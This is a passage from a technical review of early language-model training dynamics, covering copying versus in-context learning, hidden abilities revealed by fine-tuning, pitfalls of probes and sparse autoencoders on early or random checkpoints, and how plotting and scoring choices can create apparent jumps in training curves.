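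Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this by removing most of the reward for copying. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile with Pythia's configuration, for 20,000 steps (40 billion tokens). One was trained normally. For the other, called HAPAX, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a word pair that had already occurred in the same sequence, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but predicting them correctly did not lower the loss.

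HAPAX was worse at copying than the ordinary model, as intended, with 66% lower relative accuracy on repeated random sequences. On tasks where the answer is somewhere in the prompt, it did worse on 23 of the 24 tasks with a statistically significant difference. On tasks that require producing something new, it did better on 13 of 21. The results varied a lot between tasks.

| Task, with five examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
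|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Capitalise a whole word | 79.1% | 62.2% |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.1% | 15.8% |

The largest losses include classification tasks, where the same few labels recur, so an ordinary model can do fairly well by copying one from the examples. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples that did not contain the right answer, HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on 24 of 25 tasks. That comparison may favour HAPAX too much, because a model that tends to copy labels will copy wrong ones.

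The experiment makes it unlikely that most in-context learning grows out of verbatim copying. HAPAX still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment doesn't show that they are unnecessary. A stricter version also excluded near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. Its copying accuracy was 89% lower than the ordinary model's, and it did worse on 18 of 24 tasks. But it also trained on less than half of the tokens, so its worse task results may come from the reduced training rather than the weaker copying.

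Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, fell sharply in HAPAX, although the model's performance on tasks like country to capital did not. When Şahin and colleagues kept only positions that copying could not predict, both models improved gradually, with HAPAX slightly ahead. A sudden gain in the measure is therefore good evidence that a model has learned to copy, but poor evidence that it can learn new tasks from examples.

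### How a test can miss what a model has learned

A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. For example, an undertrained output layer at least partly caused Pythia's early error on "The keys to the cabinet".

An unfinished learning-rate schedule can also hide abilities. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints saved at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained for only 20 or 40 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints scored consistently lower on general benchmarks and mathematics, although they had processed the same amount of text. The shorter runs had completed their learning-rate schedules, while the long run was still partway through its own. A checkpoint's score therefore understates what the same amount of training can produce.

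Grading can hide even more of a model's ability. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave generated arithmetic word problems to an OLMo-3 checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage and measured 15.5% accuracy. The model often answered a question and then wrote another one, and the grading program sometimes took the number it graded from the second. When the program looked only at the first block of text, the same checkpoint scored 53%.

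### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

If a checkpoint fails because it doesn't recognise the task, fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset for that task) should help a lot. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. One of their datasets was MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. Without fine-tuning, the model made no progress on MNLI at any point in pretraining. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, so pretraining had been improving something that the ordinary test did not detect.

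Some of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from learning how to answer. Early checkpoints did much better when the test used the same prompt format as the fine-tuning data, while later ones could handle other formats. But fine-tuning did not help on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, even for early checkpoints that were doing badly.

A hidden improvement can also predict a visible one. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On several benchmarks, accuracy stays near chance until the pretraining loss falls below some value and then starts to climb. They describe this with a flat line that turns upward at a bend:

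$$\text{accuracy} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here *L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the score before any progress, *A* is the slope afterwards and *E* is the loss at the bend. Fine-tuning moves the bend to a higher loss, meaning that weaker checkpoints begin to succeed, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the position of the bend is close to

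$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues fitted this curve using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, all of which performed at or near chance. They then extrapolated it to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which those models began to succeed. On two benchmarks, it still worked when the best checkpoint in the fit had used only about a quarter of the compute required for success. On the other two, that checkpoint needed to have used about half.

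Fine-tuning moves the bend in the performance curve but does not remove it, so checkpoints that are weak enough fail even after fine-tuning. A higher score after fine-tuning also does not always show an ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model that always gives the most common answer in the fine-tuning data scores 2.6%. This is the frequency baseline for a fine-tuned model, so one that improves from 0% to 2% is still below it.

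### The same score at two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues provide a striking case of hidden progress. They took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and trained each one further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards some of them, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. The program rewarded correct answers in one condition and chose which answers to reward at random in the other. Each run lasted 500 updates, with four answers per update. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic word problems.

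| Tokens processed | Before further training | After correct rewards (4 runs) | After random rewards (8 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| 34 billion | 0.5% | 0.0–2.0% | 0.0–2.0% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5–8.5% | 0.0–4.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5–55.0% | 1.5–4.0% |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2.0–13.0% |
| 5 billion into the next stage | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |

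The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both score 3.5% before further training, but their best results afterwards are 8.5% and 55.0%. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint beats the best run from the earlier one, so the difference does not depend on comparing best runs. The improvement was uneven, since the best run from a checkpoint at 1,469 billion tokens reached only 19.5%. Still, the score before further training hardly moved for more than 3 trillion tokens, while the model became far easier to train on these problems.

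Whether an ability is hidden also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, the model scored 3.0% on questions about invented people and cities whose answers were in the prompt. Guessing among the four cities would give 25%, so the model was mostly failing to produce usable answers. After training with correct rewards, it scored 97.0% and 97.5% in two runs. In one of them, it correctly answered 94 of the 96 questions that required combining two facts. The same checkpoint had barely improved on arithmetic.

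None of this is evidence about frequency-driven checkpoints. Pythia's predictions finish moving away from the unigram distribution at about 4 billion tokens, and 462 billion is more than a hundred times that. The earliest checkpoint in the study, at 5 billion tokens, gained essentially nothing on either task. The other fine-tuning experiments don't provide this evidence either. Snell and colleagues could predict success on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, only from models trained with at least as much computation as a 3-billion-parameter model uses on roughly half a trillion tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports large gains between checkpoints after short fine-tuning, but only for late stages of training, and its last checkpoint got three passes through the fine-tuning data while the others got two. It is still an open question whether checkpoints from the n-gram phase have abilities that fine-tuning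 could bring out.

### Whether further training reveals an ability or creates it

In all of these experiments, the further training may itself have taught the task. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might bring out something the model could already do, or might speed up a change that had not yet happened. Changing a tiny number of added parameters moved the bend about as far as changing the whole model, which suggests that little was missing. Training an artificial prompt, with the model's own parameters fixed, barely moved the bend, which suggests that a better prompt would not have been enough.

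An early checkpoint can serve as one control. The 500 updates did not produce arithmetic in the checkpoint at 5 billion tokens, so they are not enough to create it from nothing, and the later checkpoints must contribute something. But they could contribute a readiness to learn arithmetic rather than arithmetic itself.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from correct rewards only when a group of its answers includes both right and wrong ones. If each answer has a 3.5% chance of being right, only about 13% of groups of four contain a correct one, compared with 34% if the chance is 10%. Mao and colleagues matched their two checkpoints on the single most likely answer, not on the full range of answers the models might write, so the later checkpoint could have produced correct answers more often during training and received more useful feedback.

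Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't produce a gain by identifying those answers. By this test, the ability was not simply hidden at 839 billion tokens, since no run with random rewards ended above 4.0%. Soon after the start of the next training stage, which used more selective and task-focused text, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues also removed the arithmetic problems. Starting from a checkpoint with 20.5% accuracy, they trained on random tokens placed under an instruction to solve a maths problem, again with random rewards. One run reached 68.5%, and it is hard to see how it could have learned arithmetic from that training material. Such gains are unreliable, however, as only 4 of 32 runs improved by more than ten points and average accuracy fell slightly.

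It is also unclear what the random rewards bring out. Of the arithmetic runs with random rewards, 15 ended with scores of 50% or more. When grading required the answer format specified in the prompt, none of those 15 reached 50% and 11 scored zero. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have found a more reliable way of writing out answers. A failure under random rewards is even weaker evidence about what a model can do, because another method that doesn't use correct answers might have worked.

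The best control would combine these ideas by training both checkpoints on identical responses with identical rewards, so that neither gets better feedback, and giving an untrained or very early model the same treatment. Mao and colleagues did the first part for a later pair of checkpoints, using random rewards. With one shared set of responses, the checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage gained 0.6 points on average, and one from 5 billion tokens later gained 4.5. With another set, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The difference must come from the checkpoints, because everything else was the same. Repeating this with correct rewards at 462 and 839 billion tokens would show how much of the gap between 8.5% and 55.0% is due to better feedback.

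### Early behaviours and their likely causes

The evidence is much stronger for some early behaviours than for others. Almost all the evidence for hidden abilities comes from checkpoints well past the n-gram phase.

| Behaviour | Best current explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output consists almost only of "the", commas and periods | Overall word frequency | Strong; several kinds of measurement agree |
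| Short phrases repeat in loops | Statistics of word pairs and triples | Strong for the match with n-grams, moderate for the mechanism |
| Words that fit the topic get higher probability | Some use of distant words, perhaps without their order | Moderate for the effect; no direct evidence of the cause |
| Grammar scores are above chance | A mixture of frequency and context that differs between tests | Moderate; depends on the frequency baseline for each test |
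| The model prefers a repeated name to the right one | Copying heads that develop before a suppressing head | Strong for three Pythia sizes, partial for other models |
| A repeated random sequence continues correctly | Induction heads | Strong in small models, mostly correlational in large ones |
| The model learns a new task from examples in the prompt | Mechanisms partly independent of verbatim copying | Moderate; one training experiment at one model size |
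| The wrong verb form wins, although internal states favour the right one | An undertrained output layer | Suggestive; a trained output layer may add knowledge of its own |
| The model fails a test but passes after brief further training | Unfamiliar answer format, and a growing readiness to learn the task | Moderate for late checkpoints, none for the n-gram phase |

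## What can go wrong when circuits and features are read from early checkpoints?

Ordinary tests can miss what a checkpoint has learned, so researchers also look inside it, at its internal vectors and attention heads. What they find there may support any of three claims:

- The information is present. The internal vectors differ systematically, for instance between names that have already occurred and names that have not.
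- The model uses the information. Its predictions change when someone alters or removes it.
- The finished model will use it in the same way.

Results from an early checkpoint can be mistaken for evidence of what training has taught the model or how the finished model works. In the repeated-name task, a probe detected repeated names almost perfectly when Pythia's accuracy was lowest, but most of that success was there before any training. Overwriting the state at the second mention helped the model at step 2,000 but hurt the finished model, so someone who studied only step 2,000 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about that state's role at the end of training.

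### What a probe can find before training

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a checkpoint distinguishes nouns from verbs. They collect the model's internal vector at each word in a set of labelled sentences, train the probe to predict the labels from these vectors, and score it on new sentences. A high score means the vectors contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but as Tigges and colleagues point out, the model itself may not use it.

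A probe can score well even on an untrained network. The network assigns each token a fixed random vector, so every occurrence of "river" enters it identically. A probe trained on examples where "river" is labelled as a noun can then recognise the word next time, even though the network has learned nothing about nouns. Researchers therefore need to train the same kind of probe on the step 0 checkpoint and count only the improvement over that probe's score.

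In their study of the PolyPythias runs, Van der Wal and colleagues compared probes trained on each checkpoint with probes trained on the untrained model. The probes covered seven tasks, ranging from parts of speech and sentence structure to sentiment and topic. They scored each probe by description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to pass on the correct labels with the probe's help, including the bits needed to describe the probe. They then divided the checkpoint's score by the untrained model's, so a ratio of 0.5 would mean that the checkpoint's vectors halve the number of bits. The ratio starts to fall around step 1,000 and levels off near step 10,000.

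At step 1,000, the vectors were substantially better than untrained ones, but the models still did poorly on BLiMP's gender-agreement items. The models seem to have information they do not yet use. The comparison is loose, though, because none of the seven probing tasks tests gender agreement directly. An undertrained output layer could also keep a model from expressing what it encodes.

Information can also move within a model during training. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between the subspaces that probes for the same task rely on at consecutive checkpoints, where 0° means the same subspace and 90° means unrelated ones. The angle grows until step 1,000, stays high until about step 10,000, and falls to around 20° by the end of training. A probe trained at step 1,000 may therefore fail at step 10,000 even if the model still encodes the same property. Some of this pattern comes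 from the learning rate, which the angle roughly follows, and some from the checkpoint spacing, because the number of updates between the earliest checkpoints doubles each time.

### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers use probes to test for something they have chosen in advance, and sparse autoencoders to find out what a model represents without choosing first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Researchers call the entries in this list features, and hope that each one stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or the names of rivers. There can be tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activates it, then test how well the description predicts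 where else the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to untrained models. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions.

| Version | Parameters | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | those of the finished model | as learned |
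| Step 0 | Pythia's own random starting values | random, the same at every occurrence |
| Fully re-randomised | new random values with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | random, the same at every occurrence |
| Partly re-randomised | as above, but with the trained input and output embeddings | as learned |
| Noise control | those of the finished model | a new random vector at every occurrence |

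For each version, Heap and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of a public pretraining corpus. They covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input vector has entries and could use 32 at a time. They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of them.

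The same Llama model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a passage where the feature was active on the marked tokens above one where it was not, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoder also rebuilt the vectors with broadly similar accuracy for trained and random models. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The gap narrowed as the models got larger, so comparing against a random model is more important when studying a large model.

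The noise control suggests that a random network's features are readable because the network receives the same vector every time a word occurs. Its layers turn the vector for "river" into others that remain recognisable, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "river", and the description "the word river" predicts that feature's activity well. In the noise control, two occurrences of a word have nothing in common at the input, which leaves little for a description to capture.

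Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random layers preserve such structure. Suppose that $z$ is a long list of possible features, only a few of them strongly active, and that a matrix $D$ packs them into a shorter vector $x$ with some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ then gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

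A random linear layer changes how the features are packed but not which ones are active, so an autoencoder can still be used to look for them. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments a random two-layer network also kept this structure and sometimes made its inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

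The features do differ in kind. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the share $p_t$ of a feature's total activation that falls on each token $t$ and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, the entropy rises from layer to layer, as features come to depend less on a single token. In the random models, it tends to be lower and doesn't show this rise. High entropy suggests abstraction only in features whose descriptions also predict their activity, because the noise control had consistently high entropy too.

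Heap and colleagues compared untrained models with finished ones and did not test the checkpoints in between, but their result is still a reason for caution about the n-gram phase. A model that predicts from word pairs has to represent the current token, so one would expect it to have single-token features. Random networks also have those features. Finding a clean feature for "the" at step 256 therefore doesn't show that training produced it, or that the model uses it to predict.

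The choice of random baseline also matters. The trained model's autoencoder results were closer to those of the re-randomised models than to those of the step 0 model, probably because re-randomising kept the overall size of the trained parameters. A checkpoint may therefore beat step 0 only because its parameters are larger. Comparing the checkpoint with a copy that has the same parameter sizes, randomly arranged, would rule this out.

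One standard measure better reflects how the model uses the vectors. It replaces the real vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, then with zeros, and compares how much the model's loss rises in each case. Heap and colleagues point out that this makes sense only for a trained model, since a model with random weights predicts very badly whichever vectors it gets. Early checkpoints lie somewhere in between, so a good result there may just mean that the model already predicted too badly for the replacement to raise its loss much.

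Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features from the same model. If a feature appears at step 10,000 but not at step 1,000, the language model may have changed, or the second autoencoder may have learned a different set of features. Training two autoencoders on the same checkpoint would show how much difference to expect from chance.

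### Heads that change jobs

Some internal structure in early models clearly contributes to predictions. The bigram subnetworks are one example. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed one in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They followed all 16 attention heads of a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks while it trained on part of the Pile.

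The measure in their title estimates how much information it takes to specify one head. They hold the rest of the model fixed, nudge the head's parameters at random while staying close to their current values, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta \left(\text{average loss after nudging} - \text{loss before}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the nudges favour settings with low loss. If many nearby settings work about equally well, the loss barely rises and specifying the head takes little information, whereas the head must be set precisely if most nudges raise the loss noticeably. The estimate can also use one kind of text, such as computer code, in which case it reflects what the head contributes to predicting that text.

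In the second layer, heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction heads, ended up with low values. Heads with high values had memorised many multigrams. These are common sequences, usually of three or four tokens, that may have other tokens in between, such as an opening bracket followed some words later by a closing one. Multigrams are somewhat broader than n-grams, but much of what these heads predict is still short, frequent phrases.

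The heads' functions changed during training. At step 8,500, several heads that later became previous-token, current-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. One first-layer head helped predict one set of multigrams at that step and a different set at step 50,000, the end of training. By then, removing it mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, as did removing one second-layer head.

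Wang and colleagues suspected that the first-layer heads had started passing information to the second layer, an arrangement they call the multigram circuit. To test this, they replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only where those outputs fed into the bracket-matching head. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets from about when they expected the change. The effect on simple brackets was small by the end of training.

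If someone removed each head at step 8,500 and labelled it by what the model then got wrong, the labels would be correct for that checkpoint, but many would be wrong for the finished model. The evidence that heads change roles is good because it includes interventions at different points in training. The evidence for the learning coefficient itself is weaker, because its justification assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values. The models are also far simpler than Pythia, which may not contain the same circuit.

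### Structures left over from early training

A structure that matters early can also survive into the finished model after losing most of its importance. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where many neurons respond mainly to one class of picture, such as a breed of dog. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity and found that they could reduce it considerably with little effect on accuracy. This raised the question of why networks develop selective neurons at all.

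Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer in the training history of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They measured a neuron's selectivity by comparing $\mu_{\max}$, its average activation for its favourite class, with $\mu_{-\max}$, its average for all the others:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

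A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Average selectivity rises sharply during the first pass through the training images. It then falls over the next few passes in the early and middle layers, leveling off above zero, but stays high in the last layers.

When Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, the network never reached its normal accuracy. When they began after the first pass through the data or later, accuracy hardly fell. They conclude that the selective neurons in those layers of a trained network are left over from a brief early period when training depended on them. They suspect the neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network is still almost linear.

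The evidence that networks need selectivity is weaker than the evidence that selectivity rises and falls. Strong penalties on selectivity caused the damage, while a weak one made little difference whenever it began. A strong penalty applied when training is fragile might do harm for reasons other than the loss of selectivity. Throughout training, removing the most selective neurons also did less damage than removing random ones, although it did more damage early than late.

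Ranadive and colleagues warn that the finding may not extend to language models, so Pythia's early heads may not work the same way. Still, in this case a structure was present both early and late in training, and its presence in the finished network was little evidence of whether the network still needed it.

### Algorithms that stay while their parts change

Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence that circuits do carry over from one checkpoint to another. They used four tasks: choosing the unrepeated name, completing a date range with a later year, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after a gendered name. At each of the 154 checkpoints across 300 billion training tokens, they measured performance in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those of up to 2.8 billion.

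Their search scores every connection between components by estimating how much the result would change if the connection carried information from a different prompt. It then looks for the smallest set of high-scoring connections, never more than 5% of the total, that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

The components that support a task, such as induction heads and the heads that copy the right name, appear after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. After that, the specific heads that perform the task keep changing, even while performance stays steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head starts copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stops at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as days or numbers stops doing so late in training, just as another head starts.

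To find out whether the models' way of solving the task changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the naming circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a last group makes the right name more likely or the wrong one less likely. For each of these three steps, they measured what share of the total effect came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and did not shift dramatically between checkpoints. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences between sizes.

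Given this result, someone who studies this circuit at 50 billion tokens can expect the same overall method at 300 billion, as long as the claim is about types of heads rather than a particular head. However, they tested the method over time on only this one of the four tasks, using 70 sentences. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently.

The result is much weaker evidence about the n-gram phase. The first 2,000 steps make up 1.4% of a Pythia run and contain 13 of the 154 checkpoints, eight of them from step 16 onwards, and the released suite has none at finer intervals. But Tigges and colleagues began the stability test only once every type of head was in place, and the heads for the naming task form between about steps 1,000 and 4,000, when the n-gram phase is ending or over.

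They did search for circuits before that point, but they state that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful. This is because the criterion only requires a circuit to reproduce 80% of the model's preference between two names, which a handful of arbitrary connections may do if that preference is close to zero. If the model prefers the wrong name, as at step 2,000, the criterion selects connections that reproduce the mistake.

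The sign reversal in the naming task is therefore compatible with a stable circuit, because the reversal happens while the circuit is forming and the stability begins afterwards. Tigges and colleagues suggest that analyzing a model at one point in training may be informative about earlier and later phases. Their data support this for later phases, but for earlier ones only back to the point where the circuit is complete.

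### The same heads in other training runs

A second run can show whether a head found in one model is typical. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He looked for previous-token heads, which supply the record that induction heads search. At 16 checkpoints, he had the models read ten English stories and calculated what share of its attention each head gave to the token just before the current one:

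$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to its predecessor in a sentence of $n$ tokens.

In models of every size, the strongest head begins to specialise between about steps 512 and 2,000. The curves tracking this specialisation correlate at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models start slightly earlier and reach higher values. The head's location is much less predictable. In the smallest model, it tends to form in one of two layers, depending on the seed. A claim such as "layer 3, head 2 attends to the previous token" may therefore not hold even for the same model trained again.

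The cause of this consistent timing is unclear. All these runs share a batch size, a context length and a learning-rate warm-up that ends at step 1,430, in the middle of the period when the heads form. The seeds vary the starting parameters and the order of the text, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning-rate schedule. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and a head can attend to the previous token without anything later in the network depending on it. He notes that establishing a head's function would take further tests.

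A model's parameters early in training are not much help in predicting how the run will turn out. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of each checkpoint's parameters. The two failing runs did, however, leave the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped.

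A regression on the time spent in each state explained 99% of the differences in final accuracy at that size. Such a fit is easy to get with ten runs when two of them are extreme cases, and at 160 million parameters the same method explained 3%. The method also no longer predicted final accuracy reliably when it used fewer than about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

### Early induction heads and final ones

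Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, asked how many of a finished model's induction heads are already present early in training. He compared Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models, each with about 1 billion active parameters. OLMoE sends each token through only some of its parts. He tested ten checkpoints of each model on random sequences with one repeated pair. He counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier position at least 50 times as much attention as other positions.

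He reports two numbers that seem to conflict. An early checkpoint already contains most of the final circuit by one measure, but the two circuits are mostly different by the other.

| Model | Two-thirds of the final heads present after | Share of the training run | Overlap between first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion tokens | 0.3% | 0.33 |
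| OLMoE 1B-7B | 41 billion tokens | 0.8% | 0.29 |

The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose five heads pass the test early, three pass it at the end, and two are in both groups. The early checkpoint then has two of the three final heads, but the overlap is only 2/6 because three of the early heads drop out. Searching the early checkpoint only for heads known from the finished model would miss those three. The final sets contain only three or four heads, so adding or removing one head changes these figures a lot.

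Even the strongest early heads can drop out. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at its first public checkpoint gave the right position 165 and 156 times as much attention as other positions, but these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1 by the end. In OLMo, by contrast, no early head dropped out, and the low overlap comes from heads that joined later.

The point at which heads seem to form depends on which checkpoints Xu sampled. His main series for Pythia jumps from step 512 to step 3,000, so heads that form in between seem to appear at 6 billion tokens. A separate measurement in the same paper includes step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, when the strongest head already has a ratio of 125. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its first set of induction heads may have been changing for some time by then.

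Xu also describes a signal that seems to appear before an induction head forms. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the output begins to vary along many more directions at about 0.5 billion tokens, when its attention shows no sign of the copying pattern. The same change came at least one checkpoint before the pattern in all ten final induction heads he followed. But he identified these heads in the finished models and then traced them back. The signal also rises in heads that later lose the pattern, and other kinds of heads rank above the induction heads on it, so it can't identify future induction heads by itself.

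Finally, Xu removed groups of heads to see whether those that had lost the copying pattern still mattered. Some had turned into attention sinks, which attend to the first token of the text whatever that token is, and the model no longer needed these for copying. Others now attended to earlier copies of the current token. The attention test no longer counted these as induction heads, but removing them still impaired copying, because finding the earlier occurrence is one step in continuing a repeated sequence.

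## When does a sudden rise in a training curve show a new ability?

Researchers often date a new ability, or a new kind of attention head, to the point where a curve turns sharply upward. That date can depend on which checkpoints they sampled, as it did for Xu's induction heads. The way they drew the axis, scored the answers or averaged the results can also make steady improvement look sudden or hide a real jump. Even if a rise really is sudden, the model may only have learned which words are common.

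### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

Plots of early training usually have a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the step number takes up the same width. On an ordinary axis, the first thousand steps of a Pythia run would fill only 0.7% of the plot. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the midpoint is

$$\sqrt{1 \times 143{,}000} \approx 378$$

The left half of the plot therefore shows the first 0.26% of training, and the right half shows everything else.

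Suppose accuracy climbs from 50% to 100% at a constant rate over the whole run. On the logarithmic axis, the curve has risen only five percentage points when it is 81% of the way across, and the second half of the gain falls in the last 6% of the width. The steady improvement looks like an ability that appeared suddenly at the end of training.

A linear axis, by contrast, compresses early changes. A rise from step 1,000 to step 10,000 takes up 19% of the logarithmic axis but only 6% of the linear one, where it looks abrupt. Plotting the curve on both axes shows whether the apparent jump depends on the choice of axis. Steps are an imperfect unit on either axis, because updates get larger during the learning-rate warm-up.

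### Scores that turn steady progress into a jump

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each token of an answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $L$ tokens are right with probability $p^L$. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this formula to show how smooth progress can look abrupt. For a five-token answer, the formula gives these values:

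| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens | Surprisal of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 5.0 bits |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 | 3.7 bits |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 2.6 bits |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 | 1.6 bits |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 0.8 bits |

The first improvement of 0.1 per token adds about 5 points to the exact-match score and the last adds 26, even though the number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount each time. The formula is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because in real answers one wrong token often makes the next one wrong too.

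A small test exaggerates the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.3, the model gets about one answer in 400 completely right. On a test with 100 questions, it would have a 78% chance of scoring zero, and the ability would seem absent.

Tests that ask a model to choose between two answers have a similar problem, because the score on an item changes only when the difference between the two answers' logits crosses zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a score as the probability that a continuous quantity $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so a smooth shift in $Z$ can produce a steep rise in the score. The rise is steeper when the items differ less from one another. Suppose the logit differences on a test are normally distributed, with a mean that rises from −1 to +1. If their standard deviation is 0.5, accuracy rises from 2% to 98%. If it is 2, accuracy rises from 31% to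 69%. A test made from a single sentence template should therefore be more prone to jumps than a varied one, even if the model changes by the same amount on both.

Replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer helps, but probability can also exaggerate a change. If the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one rises in a straight line from −4 to +4, the probability of the right answer goes from 2% to 98%, and 76 of those 96 percentage points come in the middle half of the rise, between −2 and +2.

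### Rises that stop at the frequency baseline

A model can rise quickly from chance level to the frequency baseline just by learning word frequencies. Pythia's predictions reach the unigram distribution between about steps 16 and 256, and on a linear axis this change looks almost vertical.

In the earlier example of 100 word pairs, the more common word was right in 65, so a model could go from 50% to 65% without learning any grammar. One way to see what remains is to express each score as a share of the room above a baseline:

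$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{100 - \text{baseline}}$$

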